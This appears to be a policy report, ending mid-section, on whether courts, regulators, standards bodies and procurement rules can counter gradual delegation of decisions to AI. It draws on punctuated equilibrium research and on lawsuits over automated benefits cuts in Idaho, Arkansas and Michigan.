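# Using courts, regulators, standards bodies and purchasing rules against low-attention AI risks

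## Gradual delegation to AI, and what it means to change venue

Gradual delegation is the transfer of decisions from people to automated systems in small, often lawful steps. It happens in benefits offices, banks, hospitals and hiring departments, usually without anyone deciding to give up control. The worry in AI governance is that many such transfers could add up to a serious harm without any single event that forces a legislature to consider it. One proposed answer, drawn from research on how policy changes, is to take the issue to institutions that can make binding decisions without mass public attention: courts, regulators, standards bodies and government purchasing offices.

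Suppose a welfare office buys software that gives each claim a risk score. In the first year, staff use the scores to put doubtful claims first, but a caseworker still reads every file and decides. The scores prove useful, and managers then ask caseworkers to write a short justification whenever they depart from the score. Agreeing takes no writing and everyone has a weekly target, so caseworkers mostly agree. Some years later, the office has more claims and fewer staff. Caseworkers now look at the score and click to confirm it, and nobody opens a file unless the claimant complains. Every letter still carries a person's name, but the office is now issuing automated decisions, meaning decisions about people made by a technical process with little or no human judgment.

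Each step in this story has a decent reason behind it and need not break any rule. But by the end, the office has lost meaningful human review, which means review by someone with the authority, information and time to change the outcome. The caseworker at the end of the story may still have the authority, but lost the information and time when the office stopped reading files.

Taking a task back from AI is harder than it looks. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, treat the state's use of AI as delegation, in which one party hands a task to another that it cannot fully watch. They expect it to be difficult for officials to understand how the system decides, for citizens to challenge the result, and for the government to take the task back. They call this last problem dependency, and it matters most for the benefits office. Once the experienced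 caseworkers have left, nobody there can read ten thousand files properly, so the office has to keep the software even if it comes to distrust it. Wuttke and colleagues call the pattern "failure by success" because the early gains are real and hide the later problems.

### The gradual disempowerment hypothesis

When one office delegates its files to AI and stops reading them, the problem is local. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that if the same thing happens across the economy, culture and the state, people could lose real influence over all three.

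Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why large institutions serve human interests tolerably well. Part of the answer is deliberate action: people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. The other part is that institutions have needed people in order to function. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to give those citizens a say. A firm that needs workers has to pay them, and those wages create demand for the things people want. Kulveit and colleagues point out that labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, while consumer spending makes up around 70% of it.

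If machines do more of the work and the thinking, both supports weaken. A strike achieves little when the employer can replace the strikers, and a state that draws its revenue from the profits of AI companies depends less on its citizens' goodwill. Competition is enough to cause this, even if nobody plots it and no AI system seeks power, because a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose ground to one that does not. People also stop training for work they expect machines to take over, which speeds up the replacement. The separate systems also affect one another, since companies that grow rich from automation can use the money to influence the policies that might have slowed it. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could end in a permanent loss of human influence, which they class as an existential catastrophe.

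This hypothesis is hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues write that the importance of human participation is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence", and for the same reason no historical case can confirm that institutions would drift away from human interests without it. A benefits office that stops reading files is also very different from a state that no longer needs its citizens, and someone can reasonably want to fix the first while doubting that it would lead to the second. Much of what courts and regulators can do rests only on the smaller claim that a person is entitled to have somebody actually consider their case. It is unclear whether such remedies would also reduce the larger danger, and Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

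### Why delegation draws little attention

The benefits office gives a journalist little to report. There is no disaster, and no date on which control passed from the staff to the software. Responsibility is also hard to assign. The supplier sold a sorting tool, the manager set a target, the minister cut the budget and the caseworker clicked a button, and each can say with some truth that someone else made the important decision. The people who lose out don't know one another. A claimant with a refusal letter may not know that a score exists, let alone that the same score has counted against several hundred others in different towns.

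Delegation also has real benefits. A claimant short of rent money is better off with an answer in two days than in six weeks. Wuttke and colleagues cite an estimate that British government services involve about a billion small transactions a year, many of them routine applications of a rule. Few people would insist on a human reading each one. A critic of delegation therefore has to object to something that mostly works at each step. The office loses its capacity for judgment even when the system is right most of the time, but without something like thousands of wrongful refusals, there will probably be no scandal.

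People seem to mind once someone explains the problem. Wuttke and colleagues ran a survey experiment in the United Kingdom in which respondents read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare decisions or bail assessments, done either by people or with AI. Descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency raised trust in government but still lowered respondents' sense of control. When descriptions stressed that officials could not understand the system, could not reverse the arrangement or offered no way to contest a decision, trust and perceived control both fell sharply. Respondents were reacting to a paragraph of text, so the results are weak evidence of how people behave when they receive a real decision. But they suggest that indifference is a poor explanation for the lack of attention.

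### AI is a prominent issue, and delegation is not

Political scientists use the word salience for how much attention the public and politicians pay to an issue. AI as a whole is clearly salient in late 2026. The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 US adults in late September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Of these, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September after public warnings about rogue AI agents, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies, even if these slowed development.

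People can have this kind of concern without making it a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) described a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from May and June 2026. About 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. The poll came before the September warnings, so the 6% figure may have risen since. But the economy and the state of democracy still dominated the November midterms. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which leaves about three in ten for everything else.

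Public concern about AI in general is poor evidence of attention to delegation, which is a narrower subject. "Keeping AI under human control" could mean having a caseworker read the file or having a switch that stops a dangerous machine. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) comes closest to a direct measure. It reports a British survey, conducted with the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024, that asked 3,513 people about eight specific uses of AI. Only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, and 24% had heard of its use to judge whether someone will repay a loan. By comparison, 93% had heard of driverless cars, although the survey classed them as not yet part of everyday life and classed welfare and loan assessment as already in use.

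The share of people concerned about AI in welfare decisions rose from 44% to 59% in about two years. Four-fifths of the public had never heard of the practice, so most of that concern probably came from people who first learned of it from the questionnaire. Awareness is only a proxy for salience, and the figures are two years old, but most people cannot prioritize an issue they have never heard of.

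Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports an online survey of 5,154 American adults from the summer of 2026, which used quotas to match the population but not random sampling. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or on who goes first for a medical procedure. Many more would accept AI as an assistant (34% for hiring, 26% for parole). This seemingly clear distinction is awkward to apply to the benefits office, where the software officially remains an assistant throughout, because an office can slip into the arrangement people object to without ever announcing it.

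### Venues, images and monopolies

A venue is an institution with the authority to make binding decisions on an issue, such as a court, an agency, a legislature or a standards body. The term comes from punctuated equilibrium theory, which the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out in 1993. According to the theory, which Cairney (2011) explains in the textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium*, policy stays much the same for long periods and then changes in bursts. Decision-makers can attend to only a few issues at a time, so they leave nearly everything else to small groups of officials and specialists who know the subject and one another.

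Such a group may hold a policy monopoly, which means that it controls the issue. It keeps control partly through the policy image, the common way of understanding and describing the issue, including both the facts and the tone. Cairney explains that insiders often present their subject as technical, dull or already solved, so outsiders see no reason to get involved. In the benefits office example, the monopoly might consist of the welfare ministry, its software supplier and the officials who watch the budget. Their policy image would be that the software modernises the office by clearing the backlog. A rival image would be that the state has stopped reading people's applications. Both descriptions are accurate, but they draw different people into the argument.

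Groups that cannot get a hearing inside a policy monopoly have a reason to go elsewhere. Venue shopping is the search for the venue most likely to decide an issue in one's favor. For example, a claimants' association that has failed to persuade a ministry may try a court or a data protection regulator, where the issue is whether the office using the software has obeyed the law rather than whether the software saves money.

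Cairney describes two ways out of a closed policy community: appealing to another institution, or appealing directly to the public to enlarge the audience. The proposal for low-attention AI risks such as gradual delegation relies almost entirely on the first. It would use venues that can act without public attention, although low public attention is also what usually protects the insiders.

### What the four quiet venues can do

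"Quiet venue" here means a venue that can decide without broad public attention. The four quiet venues differ in who can start their process and what the result binds.

- Courts can cancel a public body's decision, order it to decide again, or in some cases award compensation. Somebody with standing has to sue, which usually means a person who has suffered an injury that the court can recognise and remedy; the judgment binds the parties and, in many countries, lower courts in later cases.
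- Regulators can investigate, demand documents, order changes and often impose fines. They can act on a complaint or on their own initiative, and their orders bind the organisations they name unless a court overturns them.
- Standards bodies write technical specifications through committees of experts, many of them from industry, after a proposal from a member or a request from a government. Compliance is normally voluntary, but a product that follows a European harmonised standard earns a presumption that it meets the law.
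- Purchasing offices can refuse to buy a system, or can buy it on conditions such as a right to inspect how it works. The office or the government above it takes the first step, and the terms bind the supplier for as long as the contract runs.

These venues also get involved at different stages. A purchasing office can set terms before a system produces its first score, while a court may not hear of the matter until years later, when a claimant with a refusal letter finds a lawyer.

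### Where the two sides part

Supporters of quiet venues cite the polling problem and argue that if delegation is unlikely to become a leading political issue before it is hard to reverse, waiting for a legislature means waiting too long. Courts and agencies already have powers over unfair decisions, careless use of personal data and badly specified public contracts, which they can apply one office at a time. On this view, a series of modest rulings and contract terms can keep people involved in decisions whether or not the larger debate catches up.

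Sceptics answer that these institutions are quiet partly because they are weak, or because only well-funded insiders attend. Agencies lack staff, suppliers sit on the committees that write the standards, and an office can satisfy a judge by adding a signature. Small victories might even make matters worse by giving delegation legal approval. Few people fully hold either position, and most of the disagreement is about three questions of fact.

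Most low-profile remedies end in some form of legal requirement for human review, but that requirement may not preserve real judgment. If reviewers under pressure approve whatever the software proposes, a benefits office can fully comply without changing its decisions.

Institutions that work case by case may not be able to deal with a harm that spreads across a whole society. A court can repair the decision in front of it, but the gradual disempowerment hypothesis concerns the sum of many decisions, most of which may be defensible individually.

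Gains that depend on low attention may not last once people notice them. A ministry that loses in court can ask the legislature to change the law, and an industry that has ignored a purchasing rule for years may organise against it once the rule begins to cost money. Such backlash can undo a decision and can leave the people who won it worse off than before.

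## The case for changing venue: what punctuated equilibrium research found

Punctuated equilibrium theory rests on the idea that decision-makers have limited attention. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006), Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues take this idea from Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations make decisions with too little time and information. Specialist groups deal with thousands of issues at the same time, while Congress and the president take up a handful, one after another.

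### How a stable policy breaks

Inside a specialist group, pressure for change usually meets opposing pressure. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, compare this negative feedback to a thermostat, which turns up the heat as the room cools. In the benefits office example from the previous section, a claimants' association might complain that the risk scores are unfair. The ministry then orders a review and adjusts a threshold, which weakens the complaint. The adjustment may well be an improvement, but the office keeps delegating.

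Positive feedback is the opposite process, in which one change makes the next more likely. Politicians talk about a problem because voters seem worried, voters worry more because politicians are talking about it, and journalists cover both. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of US crime policy in the late 1960s, when press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it the country's top problem, and the number of congressional hearings all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say they can't tell which of the three trends was the main cause, because each reinforced the others.

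A punctuation can happen without a disaster. Baumgartner and colleagues compare the process to dropping grains onto a sandpile one at a time. Most grains do nothing, but occasionally one starts a landslide. This matters for gradual delegation, which may never produce a disaster. But the theory is hard to use for prediction, because nobody knows in advance which event will set off a punctuation.

According to this theory, whether an issue takes off depends on how its image and its venues interact. Suppose someone redescribes the risk scores as a failure to consider people's applications. That gives a court with no interest in office software a reason to take a case. The case brings in lawyers, expert witnesses and perhaps a reporter, who repeat the new description to people in other institutions. Some of those people then decide the issue falls within their authority too. If they write new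 rules or set up a new agency, the change can last long after interest has faded.

Environmental policy followed roughly this path. As Cairney recounts in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, environmental groups kept losing before a federal agency, so they appealed to members of Congress who had not previously been involved. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which made federal agencies study the environmental effects of their major decisions. The Act also gave the groups better access to the courts, and they soon used that access against nuclear power.

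### Schattschneider and the size of the fight

These ideas go back to *The Semisovereign People* (1960), in which the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a street fight with a crowd around it. The crowd is much stronger than either fighter, so the result depends on who joins in. The stronger fighter therefore wants to keep the fight private, while the weaker one wants to draw in bystanders.

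Baumgartner and Jones added that many of the bystanders to a conflict are inside government. A losing group can widen the conflict by persuading a single judge or committee chair that the matter is their business, without having to persuade the public. Cairney notes that a group needs broad, symbolic claims to reach the general public but can keep its case fairly technical when it approaches a new institution. For example, a claimants' lawyer can win with an argument about the duty to give reasons, even though it would not attract mass public support.

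This is the best theoretical support for quiet venues, but it leaves out half of Schattschneider's idea, which is that the weaker side wins because the crowd that joins the fight is large. Bringing in one judge widens the fight very little, and a ministry with a legal department may be able to cope with that.

### Nuclear power, venue by venue

Baumgartner and Jones's best-known case is US civilian nuclear power, where the policy monopoly was about as strong as any in American politics. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government control of the technology and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to manage it. According to an official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over safety regulation, a 1954 law let private companies build reactors, and from then on the AEC had to both promote the industry and regulate its safety. In Congress, the Joint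 Committee on Atomic Energy had exclusive jurisdiction over bills on the subject. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes it as the only permanent joint committee of modern times with the power to legislate. The AEC, the Joint Committee and the electric utilities formed what *Uranium Triangle* (2022) calls the "uranium triangle".

The monopoly's policy image was cheap power and scientific progress. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, their 1991 proposal for the book that set out the theory, Baumgartner and Jones recall that Americans in 1955 expected atomic electricity to be "too cheap to meter". After that first enthusiasm, the public lost interest and left the details to the experts, who were happy with this arrangement.

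In the late 1960s, local activists, environmentalists and some nuclear scientists began to raise doubts about safety. They started inside the monopoly's venue, at the AEC's public licensing hearings for each plant, where local opponents could take part as formal parties. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank unsympathetic to these campaigns, reports in *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment* that opponents legally challenged 73% of the licence applications filed between 1970 and 1972. They almost never got what they formally asked for, and as late as the early 1980s the regulator had not refused a single power plant licence. But the hearings took time, which cost utilities money, and they put disagreements among engineers on the public record.

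The courts gave opponents more leverage. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the AEC had to weigh environmental effects properly under NEPA, including for plants that already had construction permits. The judges were enforcing a general statute about how agencies make decisions and took no position on whether nuclear power was a good idea, but the ruling forced the AEC to rewrite its licensing procedures. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court limited this leverage by telling lower courts to stop inventing extra procedures for the regulator. It also said that the basic choice about nuclear power belonged to Congress.

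By then more committees in Congress were also holding hearings on nuclear power, and the hearings had become more hostile. In 1974 Congress split up the AEC, so that the agency regulating reactors no longer had the job of promoting them, and in 1977 it abolished the joint committee. These two changes were probably the most lasting, because they removed the institutions that had kept outsiders away.

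States and cities were the last group of venues, and the most open to legal challenge. Some used planning law to delay construction, and others passed statutes restricting new reactors. *Preemption Under the Atomic Energy Act* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1979) describes how federal courts struck down laws from California and New York City, holding that federal law already governed the subject. But the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on new plants in 1983. The ban was to last until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of the waste, and the state had justified it as protecting electricity customers from runaway costs. A ban justified by radiation safety would have been struck down because safety was a federal matter, so the policy image determined whether the state could act at all.

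Most of these changes came before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, which fixed the new image in the public mind. Cairney writes that no plant had been commissioned since 1977.

### Did the new venues cause the decline?

The timing fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler economic explanation. *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* (2001) argues that changes in financial and energy markets had already put the industry in trouble in the early 1970s. On this account, the industry's decline helped cause the protest movement, because its allies then mounted a political defence that gave opponents a visible target.

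*Uranium Triangle* notes that scholars also disagree about how much the new licensing rules contributed to the rise in construction costs. The Heritage Foundation, oddly, agrees with the theory that the opponents had a great deal of influence. But it blames activists for the industry's troubles, so it has its own reasons to think they were powerful.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Delay hurts most when interest rates are high and demand for electricity is weak, so the same lawsuit could have been a nuisance in 1965 and a serious threat in 1975. If that is right, the new venues mattered because the industry was already vulnerable. This is less encouraging for anyone hoping to slow delegation to AI, which for now usually saves the organisation money.

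Nuclear power also shows that much of a policy can survive after its monopoly breaks. The costs took about twenty years to become clear, and Cairney explains that by the time opinion turned, the policy had gone too far to reverse easily. Utilities stopped ordering reactors but kept running around a hundred of them for decades. Similarly, if a benefits office has lost its experienced caseworkers, a court could find it much easier to stop the next AI system than the one already in use.

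### How far the theory supports acting quietly

Opponents of nuclear power began in venues that few people were watching, but during the 1970s media coverage grew and negative articles came to outnumber positive ones. So the case can't show what the hearings and lawsuits would have achieved if the public had never noticed.

In *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas*, Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones summarise the 1993 findings as showing that dramatic policy changes generally went with greater attention to the issue, either across government or inside a venue that had not been involved before. The case for using quiet venues depends on the second possibility. For example, a court hearing its first case about risk scores is giving the issue new attention, even if no newspaper covers it.

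Baumgartner and colleagues write in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that reaching the high-profile agenda of Congress and the president is "a precondition for major policy punctuations", though it doesn't guarantee one. Read literally, this would mean that a quiet venue can't produce a major punctuation by itself.

The most natural way to reconcile the two is to treat the new venue as an early step. A judge or regulator acts, others notice, and the issue eventually reaches the national agenda, where the large change happens. On that reading, the theory gives good reason to expect moderate results from a quiet venue, such as a better procedure or a right to an explanation, but little reason to expect a society to reconsider how much it delegates while hardly anyone is paying attention.

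Two of the theory's other cases fit this reading. In 1959 the US Food and Drug Administration, which had no authority over pesticides themselves, used its ordinary powers over food to block the sale of a crop that contained pesticide residue. Cairney describes how the decision helped turn the attention of the press and Congress to the dangers of pesticides. In the 1990s Mississippi's attorney general tried a new legal theory against the tobacco companies, and other states copied it. Baumgartner and Jones trace the national settlement, which cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars, to such isolated local decisions. In both cases an agency or official with fairly narrow powers set off a much larger response. But both issues drew public attention, and tobacco had already been a prominent health issue for three decades by the 1990s.

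The theory leaves some room for important change that happens quietly. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge research on opponents who argue for years inside a specialist group and gradually revise their views, sometimes reaching substantial compromises. They also cite a study of federal land management in which a divided group used conflict management to avoid disruption. This kind of change looks more like patient work on a standards committee than like venue shopping, and it depends on insiders letting critics take part.

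### What happened when other groups changed venue

Later researchers found that groups choose their venues less calculatingly than the phrase "venue shopping" suggests. In *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, Pralle (2003) studied Canadian forest campaigners who took their fight against logging abroad. Because the study covers a single movement, it is better evidence of how groups choose venues than of how often those choices pay off. Pralle supports the basic theory but found that groups often experimented, chose venues that suited their organisation and identity, and changed venue when they came to understand the problem differently. A group of lawyers, for example, will tend to see a legal problem, and may sue over an AI system when a purchasing office would have been a better place to start.

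Pralle's 2006 article *Timing and Sequence in Agenda Setting and Policy Change* compares the politics of lawn pesticides in Canada and the United States. The comparison is more informative because the product and the complaint were much the same in both countries. The small town of Hudson, Quebec, restricted cosmetic pesticide use in 1991. Lawn care companies challenged the bylaw and lost in Canada's Supreme Court ten years later, and many other municipalities passed their own restrictions. The US Supreme Court also sided with towns, ruling in 1991 that federal law left them free to regulate pesticides. The industry then went to the state legislatures, and most states passed laws taking that power away from towns.

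American campaigners therefore had a favourable ruling from the highest court in the country and still lost the venue. As Pralle's title suggests, it matters when each side arrives and in what order. The industry could also shop for venues, with fifty state legislatures to choose from. Whether quiet gains generally survive this kind of response is a question for later in the report, but the comparison is a reason not to treat a legal victory as final.

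Virginie Guiraudon's *European Integration and Migration Policy* (2000) describes the case closest to quiet venue shopping, and the winners were government officials. In the 1980s, interior ministry officials in several European countries wanted tighter control of migration, but national courts had begun to protect migrants' rights, and other ministries and migrant support groups also obstructed them. The officials moved their work to meetings with counterparts from other countries, where judges, parliaments and campaigners had little access. Guiraudon argues that this explains why European cooperation on migration was so secretive and concentrated on control.

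So people could still change policy through a new venue when attention was low, and the low attention helped those who already held power to escape the courts. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) makes the related argument that companies tend to do best on issues that voters ignore. A ministry that dislikes a court ruling on automated decisions could also escape the courts this way, for example by moving the important choices into a technical working group.

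Cairney's study of Scotland's smoking ban, *Using Devolution to Set the Agenda?* (2007), examines a new venue, the Scottish Parliament. It opened in 1999 with power over health, which gave anti-smoking groups somewhere else to campaign while the government in London was still reluctant to act. Scotland banned smoking in enclosed public places in March 2006, and England followed in July 2007. The case is good evidence that a new venue can move first and put pressure on others, but it offers little support for acting quietly, since the ban was one of the new parliament's most publicised policies and the public consultation drew more than 50,000 responses.

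### The missing failures

Most of these cases involved a win as well as a change of venue. If researchers mainly study policies that changed dramatically, they will keep finding that new venues were involved, but they won't learn how often groups tried a new venue and failed.

In their 1991 proposal, Baumgartner and Jones said their book was about how powerful economic interests "can be defeated". The eight issues they studied were nuclear power, pesticides, urban affairs, tobacco, car safety, air transport, drug and alcohol abuse, and child abuse. Several of these involve an industry that lost a protected position.

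They followed their issues over 50 to 80 years, so each case includes long periods in which the monopoly held, and it would be unfair to call this simple cherry-picking. Their cases also include urban affairs, which rose up the national agenda and then fell off it, and child abuse, where there was no industry to defeat. But following one issue for decades is no substitute for a sample of attempts to change venue. To estimate how well venue shopping works, someone would have to list the lawsuits, complaints and petitions that groups brought against a set of monopolies, including forgotten ones, and record what each achieved. Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones also urge caution about generalising from case studies, because what holds for one issue may not hold for another.

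### What the statistics can show

Jones and Baumgartner used government budgets to test whether punctuations occur beyond a few dramatic cases. Yearly changes in spending should roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, if policymakers adjust smoothly to events. If they instead ignore most issues and then overreact to a few, there should be many tiny changes, few moderate ones and more huge ones than a bell curve would predict.

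Kurtosis is one way to measure this. It is the average of each value's distance from the mean raised to the fourth power, divided by the square of the variance. The fourth power makes one large departure count for far more than many small ones. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

Suppose two countries each have 100 spending programmes. In the first, half of the programmes grow by 10% and half shrink by 10%. In the second, 98 stay the same, one grows by about 71% and one shrinks by about 71%. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 10 percentage points in both countries. But the kurtosis is 1 in the first and 50 in the second, where all of the change comes from two programmes.

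US budgets look more like the second country. Baumgartner and colleagues examined 60 categories of federal spending from 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation. The distribution of yearly changes had a tall, narrow peak and long tails, meaning that most changes were small and a few were very large. Cairney reports that a normal distribution would have produced about 15 to 20 extreme values among the roughly 3,300 changes. The data included 75 increases of more than 160%, without counting any large cuts. Researchers later found the same general shape in the budgets of the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Germany, Belgium and Denmark.

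In 2009 Baumgartner and a group of European and American colleagues compared the United States, Belgium and Denmark to see whether institutions affect the shape of the distribution. They measured changes at several stages of policymaking, from legislative hearings or questions to final budgets. They proposed that each stage has its own friction, meaning the effort needed to get enough people to agree. A committee can hold a hearing on a new subject fairly easily, but a government that wants to move money has to take it from somebody. In all three countries kurtosis was higher at the later stages. Where agreement is harder to reach, institutions go longer without changing and then change more abruptly.

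For low-attention AI risks, this means that getting a committee or an agency to look at automated decisions should be much easier than getting a government to pay for caseworkers to replace them. But the study did not measure friction in courts or purchasing offices, so it offers weak grounds for ranking the quiet venues.

None of this shows that changes of venue cause punctuations. The theory predicts a long-tailed distribution, but wars, recessions and financial crises can also produce one without any change of venue. Baumgartner and colleagues tested the shape of the distribution because, they say, tracing the exact causes of all these budget changes is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Their data record how much spending changed, but not whether a court or a new committee had become involved beforehand.

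Some of the comparative evidence even points away from venues as the explanation for punctuations. Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones describe a study of French budgets since 1815, which found that the overall distribution of budget changes barely shifted even though France repeatedly redesigned its constitution and moved power between the executive and the legislature. If limited attention produces punctuations under almost any constitution, then the long tails in the distribution support the theory's claims about attention but add no support for its claims about venues.

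Budgets are also a poor guide to delegation. A court could order a benefits office to go back to having staff read every file, and if the office reassigned existing staff to do it, its spending would hardly change despite the major change in how it worked. The office could also double its software budget without changing who makes the decisions. The statistics are therefore little help in testing the claim that quiet venues can restore human judgment. The evidence has to come from what courts, regulators and the other venues have done with automated systems.

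## The case for courts: challenges to automated government decisions

A person who loses benefits because of software can force the agency to answer her if she has a lawyer, a legal claim and a judge with jurisdiction, even if no minister or newspaper has taken an interest.

Lawsuits also force agencies to disclose information. A judge has to give reasons for a ruling and will usually want to hear the agency's reasons too, and saying that a computer produced the number is a weak justification. In the United States, each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other before trial, a process called discovery, so an agency may have to admit under oath that it never checked its software.

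### What due process requires

Most of the American cases rest on procedural due process, the constitutional rule that the state must follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's property. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) lists the usual elements as notice, an opportunity to be heard and a neutral decision-maker. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers welfare benefits and that the state must offer a hearing before it stops them.

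*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set out how courts should decide what procedure is enough in other situations. They weigh three factors:

1. The private interest that the decision affects.
2. The risk that the current procedure will produce a wrong decision, and the probable value of additional safeguards.
3. The government's interest, including the money and staff time that those safeguards would take.

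George Eldridge himself lost his case. The Court let the government stop his disability payments before a hearing, partly because the decision depended on medical reports that he could answer in writing, and partly because he could later have a full hearing and recover the missing payments.

A disabled woman might have her home care cut from eight hours a day to five and receive a letter that gives only the new figure and says an assessment produced it. Her interest is very strong, since without enough help she may have to move into a nursing home. The risk of error is high because she can't correct a mistake she can't see. If the software has no record of her diabetes, for example, a letter listing the information the software used would let her point this out. The state can fairly reply that it has a limited budget and thousands of assessments to do, but printing that list costs very little,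 so she should win at least an explanation.

It is less clear that she would win the right to a human decision-maker. Suppose the software sets hours for 4,000 people and gets 400 of them wrong. Sending everyone a letter explaining their result costs $50 a person, or $200,000, and leads to 200 corrections at $1,000 each. Having a nurse reassess everyone instead costs $1,000 a person, or $4 million, and corrects 360 mistakes. The 160 additional corrections cost an extra $3.8 million, or $23,750 each, which is more than the $21,900 or so that three hours of daily care costs in a year at $20 an hour.

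These figures are invented, and judges don't calculate this way, but the example shows why the second and third factors tend to favour cheap safeguards. The letter is easy to justify, while the nurse is a close case, even though only the nurse restores human judgment to the original decision.

### Unexplained cuts in Idaho and Arkansas

Idaho's Medicaid programme, part of the US public health insurance system for people on low incomes, pays for services that help adults with developmental disabilities live in the community. The state used a statistical formula to predict each person's needs and set a budget. According to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*, recipients alleged cuts of up to 40%, and the state refused to explain the calculation because it was a "trade secret".

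The recipients sued in January 2012 (*K.W. v. Armstrong*). The federal judge blocked the cuts because the state's letters did not explain them. The order restored about $30 million a year in assistance, and an appeals court upheld it in 2015. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) treats the case as a success story for access to evidence. The state had to hand over the data behind the formula, the weight it gave each factor, and each person's inputs and results. The plaintiffs also asked for records of accuracy testing, but the state had none because it had never tested the tool.

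In March 2016 the judge ruled that the budget tool violated due process. The state had to redesign it, test it regularly, and give recipients written standards, proper notice and help with appeals. The two sides then settled. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) recounts that the state promised to build a new, constitutionally adequate tool and that the court kept the power to enforce the agreement.

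That took much longer than restoring the money. The state later wanted to withhold the manual for another assessment from recipients because of its publisher's policy, and a magistrate judge ruled that this "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group representing them. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside official who helps carry out a court's orders. ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) announced public sessions that September on how the state would choose a new assessment tool, more than thirteen years after the lawsuit began.

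Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to set hours of home care for elderly and disabled people. The state then gave that job to an algorithm called RUGs, which sorted people into categories, each with a fixed number of hours. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, was among those who lost hours and sued. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that the software failed to account for diabetes problems and handled cerebral palsy wrongly, so hundreds of people received incorrect hours. *The Automated Administrative State* uses the case as an example of officials who did not find these errors because they lacked the expertise.

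The Ledgerwood plaintiffs won because Arkansas law requires an agency to tell the public what a proposed rule will do, and the state's notice had not mentioned the new method. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm in 2017, and a trial judge permanently barred it the following year. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that the hours were wrong, which makes this a powerful type of claim. But an agency that loses for lack of notice can publish a proper notice and try again.

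Arkansas did adopt another algorithm. *Victories Against AI*, an account by the advocates who brought both cases, describes how the replacement led to severe cuts for a different group of disabled and elderly people. The advocates sued again and overcame qualified immunity, a doctrine that shields officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. The case settled in 2023.

### Michigan and the missing decision-maker

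In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency started using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to look for fraud. The software compared claimants' records with employers' filings and sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to anyone whose records didn't match. If the claimant chose the wrong option or failed to answer within ten days, MiDAS issued a finding of fraud. The agency could then demand a penalty of up to four times the benefits and take money from the claimant's wages and tax refunds. No human took part in these findings until August 2015.

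Gilman (2026) reports in *Code and Consequences* that the state used MiDAS to accuse more than 40,000 people of fraud over about two years. More than a thousand of them declared bankruptcy. A later official review of over 22,000 findings concluded that 93% of them, more than 20,000, involved no fraud.

When claimants sued, officials argued that MiDAS, not any human decision-maker, was responsible for taking the money. A federal appeals court rejected this argument at an early stage of *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. Cen and colleagues explain that the judges held that the officials had introduced and overseen the system and had knowingly enforced its invalid findings. The judges also used the 93% figure in the *Mathews* test as evidence of a very high risk of error. The ruling matters well beyond unemployment benefits because delegation tends to blur responsibility, as in the benefits office where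 everyone could point to someone else, and here a court placed responsibility on the people who ran the system.

The remedies were less impressive. The state settled the first case in 2017 by agreeing to suspend automated fraud findings and review old cases individually. A second ended in 2024 with $20 million for about 3,000 claimants. *Cahoo*, the case against the private contractors, settled for $180,000 shared by four people. Some of the people the state accused had waited a decade for compensation. Gilman argues that due process was designed to restrain human officials and that individual hearings can't deal with errors on this scale, especially when nobody at the hearing can see how the system works.

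It is also hard to credit the courts alone. The first lawsuit began in 2015, the same year people returned to the process, but journalists were investigating too. The 93% figure came from a government review of thousands of files, which no individual claimant could have carried out.

### When the court can't see inside

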